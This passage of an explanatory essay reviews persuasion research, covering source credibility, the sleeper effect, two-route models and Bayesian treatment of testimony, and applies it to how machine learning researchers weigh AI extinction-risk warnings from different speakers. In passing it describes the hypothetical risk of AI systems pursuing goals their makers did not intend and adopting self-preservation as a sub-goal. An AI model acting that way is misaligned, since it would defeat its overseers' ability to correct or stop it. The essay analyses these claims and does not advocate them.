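# Source credibility and identity-protective cognition: what persuasion research says about how machine learning researchers receive AI risk claims

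## What is the question, and who counts as an outsider or a peer?

Source credibility is the degree to which an audience considers a speaker expert and trustworthy. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how much it affects whether people accept a message, often by showing different people the same message under different names. Identity-protective cognition is a newer idea from research on public disputes about risk. It holds that people credit or dismiss evidence according to whether it supports the position that marks membership in their group. Both ideas are relevant to a debate in and around machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data. Some people warn that advanced AI systems could cause severe harm, up to human extinction. ML researchers would have to do much of the work to prevent this, and they hear the warning from philosophers,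 colleagues, company heads and campaigners. The question is how much their response depends on who is speaking.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a *Statement on AI Risk* whose signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The question is whether an ML researcher would respond differently to that same sentence depending on which of four people said it: a philosopher who has never trained a model, an ML professor who has never campaigned about AI risk, the head of a company that sells AI, or someone who has warned about AI risk for many years and also publishes in ML.

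The signatures make this less artificial than it sounds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two professors who helped to found modern ML, signed the sentence. So did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center and publishes in ML. Philosophers signed too. The Center sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put Hassabis and Amodei in the first group and Altman in the second.

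### Three things inside the word "outsider"

A peer is someone whom ML researchers recognise as a working member of their field. They may regard a speaker as an outsider because the speaker knows too little ML, or because they see the speaker as part of another community, even if he or she knows plenty of ML. They may also do so because they suspect that the speaker would make the claim whether or not it was true.

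| Speaker | Expertise in ML | Membership in the field | Motive a sceptic may suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | Little | No | Attachment to a thesis |
| ML professor with no history of advocacy | High | Yes | None obvious |
| Head of an AI company | Varies from person to person | Partial | Sales, investment, favourable regulation |
| Long-standing advocate who publishes in ML | High | Disputed | Loyalty to a cause |

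People who argue about real speakers mix the columns together. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and commentator who does not speak for ML researchers, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), and his reply involves every column. He accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, since Coxon had worked there for about three years, but judged some of his other claims "out of his expertise". He also commented on Coxon's membership, calling him an apparent "card-carrying member" of the "Doomer" party. Finally, he reported that other people were questioning Coxon's motive by painting him as a Democratic operative, a charge Marcus rejected for lack of evidence.

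As Marcus's distinction implies, expertise is specific to a question. Knowing how to train a network and knowing whether a future system could defeat human control are different kinds of knowledge, and few people have both. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The few safety researchers in the sample knew slightly less about standard ML concepts than the others did. So the philosopher in the example may know the argument for extinction risk better than the professor does, and the researcher listening to both may not be able to tell.

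Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports an objection from the opposite side. The linguist Emily Bender complains that when the news media decide who counts as an expert, they believe industry insiders too readily and put critics in a "sceptics box". For Bender, working on AI isn't enough to make someone an authority on what AI will do. An ML researcher who trusts peers on extinction risk because they are peers could be making the same mistake.

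Being a peer depends on how someone argues as well as on their job. Field draws on the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasted two approaches to AI safety. The engineering approach starts from problems in present or past ML systems, while the philosophy approach reasons about the limit of very advanced systems and tolerates thought experiments that present systems make implausible. An ML professor who argues by thought experiment may therefore sound less like a peer than a philosopher who presents experiments on current models. This means that comparing what philosophers and ML professors actually write cannot show the effect of the author's name alone.

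Company heads attract the most suspicion about motive. Andrew Ng, a prominent ML researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, told a conference in October 2026 that businesses had "strong incentives" to talk up AI fears. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he listed publicity, money from investors who infer that a dangerous technology must be a powerful one, and rules that would keep out freely available rival models. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise treated extinction warnings as advertising. Ng also called the warning itself ridiculous because, he said, the technology does not work that way. His remarks do not show which judgement came first. The order matters because a listener may reject a claim when the speaker looks self-interested, or may look for a selfish motive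 when the claim already seems absurd.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, replies that the company heads gave these warnings before they had companies. Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, and Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013. This is good evidence against the sales-pitch theory of how their beliefs began, but it does less to establish them as peers. A decade of warnings also makes someone a long-standing advocate, so a determined sceptic who accepts that Altman is not making a sales pitch may simply move him to the bottom row of the table. People who offer reassurance can have motives too. Jensen Huang, who dismissed the warnings as "made up", runs Nvidia, which sells the chips.

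Each cause of outsider status has its own research tradition. Expertise is studied in the tradition that Carl Hovland began for the US War Department during the Second World War and continued at Yale. The encyclopedia entry *Persuasive Communication* (2022) traces the study of persuasion largely to the book he wrote with Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, who separated the source of a message from the message and its audience. They divided a source's credibility into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker would say what he or she knows). Suspected motive falls under trustworthiness, and in the 1970s it became the subject of attribution research, which studies how listeners work out why a speaker takes a position. Membership is the subject of research on cultural cognition, the legal scholar Dan Kahan's thesis that people's beliefs about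 risk tend to follow the values of the groups they belong to. Kahan's *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017) describes people selectively crediting and dismissing evidence in patterns that match the beliefs predominant in their group. Kahan's listeners want to know whether the speaker is likely to be right, as Hovland's do, but they also want to protect their place among friends and colleagues.

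### Claims about the world and criticisms of a field

AI risk claims say that advanced AI systems could cause severe harm, up to human extinction, for example by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. They vary widely in strength and detail. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, but gives no probability or mechanism. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute express near certainty in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A researcher can agree with the Center's statement and think Hubinger's estimate is far too high.

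Some of these claims come with an accusation. Coxon wrote that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". This charges particular people with recklessness, whereas the claim that AI might kill everyone by 2030 is about the world, and its truth doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the people involved. An ML researcher who hears the charge may work beside those people, may have taught them, or may be one of them. The charge is often implicit, because if a field's ordinary work leads towards catastrophe, a listener in the field can infer that the people doing it are at least careless. The Center's sentence is an unusually mild form of the claim because it mentions no culprit.

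The difference matters for reading the evidence because psychologists have studied the two separately. Experiments on source credibility mostly concern claims about the world. In separate experiments on criticism, psychologists report an intergroup sensitivity effect, in which people take criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member. If a researcher bristles at the philosopher and listens to the professor, the cause could be doubt about the philosopher's competence or resentment at being criticized by an outsider. Better credentials might reduce the doubt but would do little for the resentment. The two mix more easily once a debate has labels. Field observes that online argument over existential risk has begun to turn "tribal", with names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", so that an opinion about a technical matter also signals which side someone is on.

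### How a persuasion experiment works

If a survey found that ML researchers agree more with risk claims by ML professors than with those by philosophers, that would not show that the speaker's identity made the difference. The professors might have made better or milder arguments, and the researchers who read philosophers might differ from those who don't. Polls on the Center's own sentence are hard to compare for the same reason. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with its wording, while about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The two groups differ in age, education and the year they answered, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports both figures, warns against comparing them directly for reasons like these.

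Experimenters deal with this by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the message. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything else, including their prior attitude (the view they already held). Participants mark their agreement on an opinion scale, commonly from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and many experimenters ask both before and after the message. A comparison group reads something unrelated, or the message without the feature under study, so that experimenters can see how people would have answered anyway.

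The result is an effect size, the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual spread of answers. Say that researchers who see the Center's sentence under a professor's name average 3.6, and those who see it under a philosopher's name average 3.3. In Field's survey the standard deviations for nine statements about AI ran from 1.03 to 1.32, so 1.2 is a realistic spread. The effect size is then

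(3.6 − 3.3) / 1.2 = 0.25.

A quarter of a standard deviation is a modest effect. It is what would happen if the professor's name moved three readers in ten up one step on the scale and didn't change the other seven's ratings. It is also hard to detect. With 22 people in each of two groups, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect itself. An experimenter would need roughly 250 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold.

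Field assigned his experts at random to one of four readings: an excerpt by Russell on the fear of misaligned AI, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading, which left about 22 in each group. Respondents rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, though Field found no reliable difference in how far the readings changed opinions. Even a larger sample would not have shown whether Russell's excerpt did best because he is a famous AI scientist or because of his argument, since each author came with a different text.

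Randomised attribution removes that ambiguity. Everyone reads the same text under a randomly assigned name, so any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance comes from the name. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students an identical article on whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built, attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They wrote it so that either could have been the author. Javdani and Chang, in *Who Said or What Said?*, used the method on 2,425 economists in 19 countries, who judged statements by prominent economists under a mainstream or a less mainstream name. Their design also included a condition with no name, according to an early abstract reported by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Ideological bias and argument from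 authority among economists* (2019). Without that condition, a gap between the two names could not show whether one helped, the other hurt, or both.

Randomised attribution has a limit that social psychologists were already debating in the 1940s, which is that a name can change what readers take the words to mean. The textbook chapter *persuasion and attitude change* gives a simplified account of a 1936 study by Irving Lorge. In that account, American students agreed that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing" when they thought Thomas Jefferson had written it, and disagreed when they thought Lenin had. They may have trusted Jefferson more, but they may also have reasonably pictured a different rebellion. The phrase "a global priority" is just as open to interpretation. A suspicious researcher may take it as a request for licensing rules that shut out competitors when it comes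 from the head of an AI company, and as a call to stop building when it comes from a long-standing advocate. The experiment measures the combined effect of trust and changed meaning, unless the experimenter also asks readers what they thought the sentence was proposing.

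## When does a credible source change minds?

The article about atomic submarines was one of four that Hovland and Weiss gave to the same students, and the author's name mattered far more for some articles than for others. The other three were about whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas in the country by 1955. The experimenters wrote two versions of each article, one for each side, using essentially the same facts, and printed an author or publication at the end.

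The students were taking an advanced history course at Yale. They first filled in what looked like a national opinion survey, which mixed the four questions with unrelated ones, and rated the trustworthiness of a long list of writers and publications. Five days later the senior experimenter stood in for their lecturer and asked them to read some recent articles, to give him live data for a talk on the psychology of communication. Each booklet had all four articles, two under names that students generally trusted and two under names they generally didn't. The students answered questions right after reading and again, without warning, four weeks later. Attendance was voluntary, and only 61 of the 223 students came all three times, which left 244 readings, half of them under a trusted name.

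| Topic | Trusted name | Distrusted name | Net change at once | Net change after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* (94.7%) | A mass-circulation picture magazine (5.9%) | 22.6 / 13.3 | 16.1 / 20.0 |
| Atomic submarines | Robert Oppenheimer (93.7%) | *Pravda* (1.3%) | 36.0 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 13.9 |
| Steel shortage | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* (80.9%) | A right-wing, anti-union columnist (17.0%) | 22.9 / −3.8 | 11.4 / 11.5 |
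| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* (89.2%) | A film-gossip columnist (21.2%) | 12.9 / 16.7 | 3.2 / 10.0 |
| All four | | | 23.0 / 6.6 | 12.3 / 13.9 |

The brackets show the share of students who rated each name trustworthy. Net change is the percentage of readings after which the student's opinion had moved towards the article, minus the percentage after which it had moved away. The figure for the trusted name comes first.

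Immediately after reading, students' net shift towards the author's view was about three and a half times as large for trusted authors as for distrusted ones. Most of that difference came from the articles on submarines and steel. On cinemas, the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*, but with about 30 readings for each source, that result may be due to chance.

The students learned about as much from authors they distrusted as from authors they trusted. On a four-question quiz about each article, they averaged 3.36 right answers when they trusted the named author and 3.26 when they didn't. Four weeks later the averages were 2.58 and 2.67. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's position as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". They took this to mean that people learn a message and accept it in separate steps, and that the author's name affects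 only acceptance.

They also asked whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion. Students who already agreed with the article said yes 71.7% of the time when it carried a trusted name and 51.2% when it carried a distrusted one. For students who disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. So prior agreement increased yes answers about as much as a trusted name did.

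Hovland and Weiss attributed every article to a named source. They acknowledged in a footnote that they therefore couldn't tell whether the trusted names had made the articles more persuasive or the distrusted names had made them less so.

### The sleeper effect

Four weeks later, the difference between trusted and distrusted sources had disappeared. Students agreed less with the trusted sources than they had at first, and more with the distrusted ones. Hovland had seen something similar during the war, when soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film differed more in their opinions from soldiers who hadn't after nine weeks than after five days. He and his co-workers called this a sleeper effect, in which a message that people at first discount because of its source becomes more persuasive later.

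This famous result rests on small numbers. The net gain for distrusted sources rose from 8 of 122 readings to 17, an increase of nine.

Hovland and Weiss settled on the explanation that readers can remember a source without thinking of it when asked about the topic. A reader might remember that *Pravda* published the article, for example, but not think of *Pravda* when asked about submarines. They also found some support for a stronger explanation, that people forget who said something sooner than they forget what was said. Among students who had disagreed with a distrusted author, 55.3% could still name him after four weeks, compared with 76.7% of those who had agreed with him. Hovland and Weiss chose the weaker explanation because most of the students who had disagreed still remembered the author.

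In 1953 Hovland and his student Herbert Kelman tested this. High-school students listened to a recorded talk in favour of treating juvenile delinquents leniently. The introduction presented the speaker either as a juvenile court judge or as a man out on bail on a drugs charge. Three weeks later, half of the students heard the introduction again before they gave their opinions. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, converted the results into effect sizes. The judge's advantage over the man on bail was 0.35 standard deviations straight after the talk. Three weeks later it was 0.02 among students who got no reminder and 0.75 among those who heard the introduction again. The students had evidently kept their view of the speaker, and a reminder was enough to make it affect their opinions again.

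Researchers then disputed the sleeper effect for a few decades, and some reviewers in the 1970s thought it so unreliable that researchers should give up on it. The dispute arose partly because the term covered two patterns. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who discounted a message come to agree with it more over time, and their agreement rises more than that of people who never saw it. In a relative sleeper effect, agreement with the discounted message only holds up better than agreement with the trusted one, which fades as usual.

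In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled 72 data sets to see which pattern was real. Each experiment gave people a persuasive message with some reason to discount it, then measured their opinions at least twice. The first follow-up came 18 days later on average. By then, agreement had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations when the message came with a reason to accept it, such as a credible source, and had risen by 0.08 when it came with a reason to discount it. But agreement also rose by 0.08 among people who had seen no message, so the average rise can't be attributed to the message. The pooled data therefore supported the relative effect but not the absolute effect. Even for Hovland and Weiss's four topics, the estimated rises ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

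Kumkale and Albarracín found that the rise was larger under some conditions, which an average across 72 data sets can hide. The message has to be convincing by itself, because otherwise there is no effect to recover. The reason for discounting it also has to be strong enough to cancel that effect at first, since there is little room for a rise if people believe the message despite the warning. Readers need to be able and motivated to think about the arguments, and it helps if they learn of the reason for doubt after reading them.

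The order of a message and a warning about its source matters because people who first hear that a speaker is unreliable may not bother with the arguments. In one experiment by Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues, readers saw a case against the four-day working week and a notice discrediting it. When the notice came after the article, agreement later rose by 0.30 standard deviations for a long version and 0.23 for a short one. When the notice came first, agreement fell by 0.08. Pratkanis and his colleagues treated the article and the notice as opposing messages and argued that people forget the most recent one fastest, so a notice that comes last loses its effect while the article still influences readers. Most of these experiments were small, with about 27 people in the typical group that had reason to discount the message, so I would trust the general pattern much more than any single figure.

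The pooled data also resolve the question Hovland and Weiss left open. Messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than the same messages with no source given, while messages that came with a reason for doubt were less persuasive. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that people consider an unnamed source credible unless something suggests otherwise. If so, a good reputation mostly helps speakers by sparing them the loss of influence that a bad one would cause. Doubt rarely erased a message's effect entirely. In the data sets that allowed the comparison, people who had reason to doubt a message still agreed with it slightly more, on average, than people who never saw it, and there was no sign of a backlash. However, few of these speakers belonged to a rival group, and the students had little stake in most of the topics.

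Misinformation researchers now assume that the effects of source credibility fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, whose full title reports that fake-news warnings help only briefly, treats the warning label as the reason for doubt and predicts that people will stop connecting it with the story in memory. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a study of how people go on using retracted information, participants waited 45 minutes before the test so that the immediate effects of source credibility would disappear.

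An advocate's name may be harder to separate from the argument. Hovland and Weiss used sources that could plausibly have argued either side, but they warned that some speakers are so closely tied to a position that people think of the speaker whenever they think about the issue. They expected no sleeper effect in such cases. Someone who has warned about AI for twenty years is a speaker of this kind. An ML researcher who comes across the argument again will probably come across the name again too, like the students Kelman reminded of the source.

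### Expertise and trustworthiness

None of these experiments separates expertise from trustworthiness. A Yale student who rejected *Pravda* on submarines may have thought that Soviet journalists didn't know the facts, or that they knew them and would lie. Oppenheimer had the advantage on both counts, as did Kelman's judge over the man on bail. Hovland and Weiss asked their students only how trustworthy each source was in general, not how much it knew about the topic. The gossip columnist may have done no worse than *Fortune* because she presumably knew something about the film business, even though few students trusted her. This is a guess, since Hovland and Weiss did not look into why the topics differed.

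The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A philosopher who ML researchers think knows too little about ML could learn it or find a co-author who knows it. But showing that he understands the technology doesn't help the head of an AI company whom they suspect of salesmanship. It might even make him look worse, since a speaker who knows the truth and has a reason to distort it is more worrying than one who is confused.

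Much of the literature treats credibility as a single quantity. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and concluded that a highly credible source generally persuades people better than a less credible one. The review also found that high credibility can make a source less persuasive, depending on the speaker, the message, the channel, the audience and what the speaker wants to change. Credibility therefore should not be treated as a fixed advantage that a speaker has with every audience.

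Recent experiments have begun to test the components of credibility separately. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, had Australians read articles in which someone disputed a scientific claim. The researchers independently varied whether the person had expertise in the subject and whether the person had a vested interest, so they could distinguish the two effects. Their three samples had only 105, 110 and 105 people, so the study is more useful as a model for later work than as a measure of how much each component matters.

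Andrews, Walter and Atad (2025) point out in *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?* that people in most experiments learn who the speaker is before they hear the message. In public life, people often learn the speaker's position first and the qualifications later, if at all. By then they may judge the qualifications by whether they like the position. The researchers ran one experiment with an expert source (474 people) and another with a non-expert (411), varying whether people learned the source's position on a scientific topic before or after the qualifications. They concluded that the idea that credible sources communicate effectively about value-laden topics needs qualifying.

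If credibility depends on position in this way, a correlation between credibility and agreement doesn't show which causes the other. A survey might find that ML researchers who think Hinton credible agree with him about extinction, but they might think him credible because they already agree. Hovland and Weiss found mixed evidence for this effect. Their students thought an article fairer when they already agreed with it, but their ratings of the sources' general trustworthiness did not change significantly after they read the articles, perhaps because one article on a subject like steel is too little to damage a source's reputation.

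### Two routes to a changed opinion

By the 1970s, psychologists had run many experiments in which who was speaking affected persuasion and many in which it didn't. Two theories from the 1980s attribute the difference to how hard the audience is thinking. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration-likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking a message through. Shelly Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model, in which a heuristic is a simple rule such as "experts can be trusted".

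Petty and Cacioppo argue that people think a message through only when they are both able and motivated to. Being able takes time, some knowledge of the subject and freedom from distraction. Motivation usually comes from knowing that the outcome will affect them. People who meet both conditions consider each argument and form their opinion from their reactions. Strong arguments produce agreement and weak ones produce objections, whoever is speaking. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route.

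People who lack the ability or motivation to think through the arguments form a view by the peripheral route, relying on something easy to judge, such as the speaker's expertise or how many other people agree. Thinking through the arguments can lead to the same opinion at first, but that opinion should last longer because people still have their own reasons for it after they have forgotten the speaker.

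In Chaiken's model, people think only as much as they need to feel confident enough in a judgment. For an unimportant question, a rule such as "experts are usually right" may be enough. When the question matters more, they also examine the arguments, but they don't necessarily drop the rule, so the speaker and the arguments can both affect the judgment. Petty and Cacioppo first described more of a trade-off, in which people who thought more about the arguments relied less on the speaker. Petty later revised their model so that both could affect a judgment at once.

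Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the basic prediction in 1981. University students listened to a proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Some heard that the exam might start the following year, soon enough to affect them, and others that it might start in ten years. Some heard strong arguments backed by data, and others heard weak ones based on anecdote and opinion. They were also told that the proposal came from either a commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated by then responded mainly to the source.

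Chaiken (1980) found much the same with likability in place of expertise. Readers who felt involved in the issue changed their opinions more when the message contained more arguments, and the speaker's likability did not affect them. Uninvolved readers were swayed by the speaker's likability instead.

ML researchers know the subject and the outcome concerns them, so on the simplest version of either theory they should weigh the arguments and ignore the source. The main reason to doubt this is an experiment that Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran published in 1994. They gave students a description of a new telephone answering machine, attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or to a sales leaflet from the discount chain Kmart. In one version the machine was clearly better than its rivals on the features that mattered, in another it was better only on trivial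 ones, and in a third the evidence was mixed. Some students believed that their opinion would count heavily in deciding whether the machine went on sale, and others believed it would hardly count.

Students who thought their opinion hardly counted relied on the source. Those who thought it counted took the central route, reading carefully and relying on the evidence when it was clearly strong or clearly weak. When the evidence was mixed, the source influenced these careful readers too, partly by affecting their reasoning. They had more favourable thoughts about the same evidence when they believed it came from *Consumer Reports*.

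This is one experiment with students and a household appliance. But AI risk claims are about systems that nobody has built, and well-informed people read the available evidence in opposite ways, so these claims probably don't fit the clear-cut case. A researcher who has read the arguments carefully and found them thin cannot conclude from that careful reading alone that the author's name had no influence.

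### What difference a prior attitude makes

The students in these experiments rarely had strong opinions about comprehensive exams or answering machines beforehand. Most ML researchers, however, have heard of AI risk, and many have a view on it. Kumkale and colleagues examined whether the two-route predictions hold for people who already have an opinion.

The meta-analysis covered 54 data sets from 18 reports. Each compared a credible with a non-credible source for a message that contained arguments, and measured opinions at least twice afterwards. It excluded studies in which participants had not noticed the intended difference in credibility. It expressed the credible source's advantage in each data set as an effect size. Removing one outlier, a tiny study with an extreme result, left 53 data sets and 4,502 people.

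Overall, the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations immediately after the message, or 0.42 with a method that allows the true effect to differ between studies. About two weeks later the advantage had fallen to 0.21 or 0.23, depending on the method. These effects are modest. The initial advantage is somewhat larger than the quarter of a standard deviation in the example of the professor and the philosopher, and the later one is about the same.

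The researchers inferred from the topic whether people had a prior attitude. They assumed that people already had opinions on current controversies such as gun control and everyday matters such as brushing one's teeth, but not on a fictitious product or an invented organisation's platform. They used three indicators of how able or motivated participants were to think about the message: how much they knew about the subject, whether they saw the message more than once, and whether the outcome affected them.

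| Condition | No prior attitude | Prior attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 (16) | 0.33 (15) |
| High knowledge | 0.46 (8) | 0.24 (14) |
| Message seen once | 0.78 (10) | 0.27 (29) |
| Message repeated | 0.53 (14) | no studies |
| Outcome matters little to participants | 0.62 (22) | 0.31 (18) |
| Outcome matters to participants | 0.73 (2) | 0.33 (10) |

Each figure is the credible source's advantage immediately after the message, in standard deviations, with the number of data sets in brackets. The largest effects are for people who had no opinion on a topic, knew little about it and saw the message once, so they had almost nothing to go on except the speaker. Among people who had no prior opinion, knowing more about the subject reduced the speaker's influence, as the two-route theories imply. Among people who already had an opinion, the advantage was smaller, and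 neither knowledge nor the importance of the outcome made a reliable difference to it.

The way the effects faded fits the idea of a shortcut. Among people with no opinion and little knowledge, the advantage of 0.75 fell by 0.39 in about two weeks. Among people with no opinion who saw the message only once, the advantage fell by 0.51. When the message had no source, the change in people's opinions faded by only 0.07 over the same period.

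Kumkale and colleagues claim that being able and motivated to think changes how much the speaker counts only for people who have no opinion yet and can't form one from the message. For everyone else, the old opinion has much of the influence that the speaker would otherwise have. A credible source still has an advantage among people who already have opinions, but it is smaller, ranging from 0.24 to 0.33.

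These results warrant caution because the researchers inferred prior attitudes from the topic instead of measuring them, so a student who had never thought about gun control counts as having a view on it. The studies on unfamiliar topics also differ from those on familiar ones in other ways, and nobody was randomly assigned to have an opinion. The test of whether the outcome mattered is especially weak for people without a prior attitude, because one side of the comparison has only two data sets. No study repeated the message for people with a prior attitude, so that comparison is missing.

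Kumkale and his co-authors included only studies that measured opinions at least twice, because they needed repeated measurements to see how effects fade. Most persuasion experimenters measure opinions once, straight after the message, so the meta-analysis excludes the experiments on the graduation exam and the answering machine. It also excludes Chaiken's 1980 experiments, because the published statistics were not sufficient. The meta-analysis is therefore a separate body of evidence on the two-route theories, without much of the work that made them famous. It can't show that those experiments were wrong, but it gives a reason to doubt that their results carry over to people whose minds are partly made up.

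Some of the individual data sets bear on whether giving evidence makes the speaker's credibility matter less. In a 1966 dissertation, James McCroskey presented messages about capital punishment and federal control of education, with and without supporting evidence, under more and less credible names. In one pair of conditions, evidence seems to have wiped out the more credible speaker's advantage, which was 0.35 without evidence and −0.18 with it. In the other three pairs, the advantage was 0.32 without evidence and 0.30 with it, 0.45 and 0.31, and 0.26 and 0.41, so in the last pair it was larger with evidence. His groups had 80 or 107 people each, which is large for this literature, but the results don't show that good evidence will reliably make an audience ignore who is presenting it.

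If American students' reactions to capital punishment carry over to professionals' reactions to claims about their own field, a knowledgeable ML researcher with a settled view on AI risk would belong in the cell with the smallest figure, 0.24. Kumkale and colleagues name two kinds of people for whom it might not hold. People who distrust their own opinion and want to be surer of it may give more weight to what they hear. People who want acceptance from the speaker's group may follow the speaker even against their own prior attitudes and knowledge. None of the 54 data sets was set up to test that.

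## Can it be reasonable to discount an outsider?

It can be reasonable to let an author's name influence your opinion of a claim. Hovland and Weiss's students could not check for themselves whether an atomic submarine was practicable, and the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb was a better guide than a Soviet newspaper. Anyone who can't check a claim has to judge how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. That likelihood varies between speakers, so a listener who treats them all alike is ignoring evidence.

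### Testimony as evidence

Philosophers have used probability theory to study when it is reasonable to discount a source. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) treats witnesses, scientists and instruments as sources of information, and covers how reliable and independent they are and how plausible their reports are. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies the same approach to everyday arguments.

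The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When the evidence is somebody's assertion, it is the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that the speaker would make it if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

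Suppose an ML researcher thinks an AI risk claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She hears it from someone who would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 9 and the probability rises to 4/13, or about 31%. The table gives the same calculation for other speakers, with made-up but plausible probabilities.

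| Who makes the claim | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An informed and honest speaker | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| A speaker who can barely tell | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| A speaker who would say it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| A known sceptic who changes sides | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% |
| Two informed speakers, independently | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 64% |
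| Two informed speakers, one repeating the other | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |

Lack of expertise and lack of trustworthiness both push the likelihood ratio towards 1. A sincere philosopher who knows no ML may say much the same thing whether or not the claim is true, because he can't tell. A salesman may know whether it is true but say the same thing regardless. In either case, the researcher is right to change their mind very little.

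A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves her probability at 10%, so a company head's dubious motives are a reason for her to ignore his warning, but not to become more sceptical than she was. Her probability should fall only if the ratio is below 1, which would mean that the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a known liar.

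### What a doubtful speaker can achieve

Hahn and colleagues also model the speaker's reliability separately from the message. Say the researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that the speaker is perfectly reliable, and a 40% chance that he might as well be tossing a coin. The probability that he makes the claim is then

if true: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

if false: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

These are the informed speaker's numbers from the table, but here they describe a speaker whose reliable version is never wrong. His evidence could not be any stronger, yet the researcher gets only to 31%, because she still doubts whether he is reliable. Even if he says he has a proof, or ten proofs, she should stay at 31% as long as she has only his word for them. If the unreliable version is a committed advocate who would always make the claim, the numbers become 1 and 0.4, and the ceiling drops to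 22%.

To see whether people reason at all like this, Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 97 sixth-form students in Wales read short conversations in which, for example, a speaker called a drug safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Better evidence and a better source both raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the model predicted.

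In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates gave their own opinion of an energy drink before and after reading an argument for it, attributed to either a consumer watchdog or the same junk email. The source made a significant difference when the argument was middling (endorsements from sports teams and players), but not when it consisted of statistics or was a silly one about bubbles and the drink's name.

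Hahn and colleagues regard this as compatible with their model, but it is weak support. With 20 students in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about half a point on the 11-point scale, and the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result for the statistics also fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a ceiling. The email was the students' only evidence that independent tests had found anything, yet they seem to have believed it about as much as they believed the watchdog. They may have taken the figures at face value.

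### Speaking against interest

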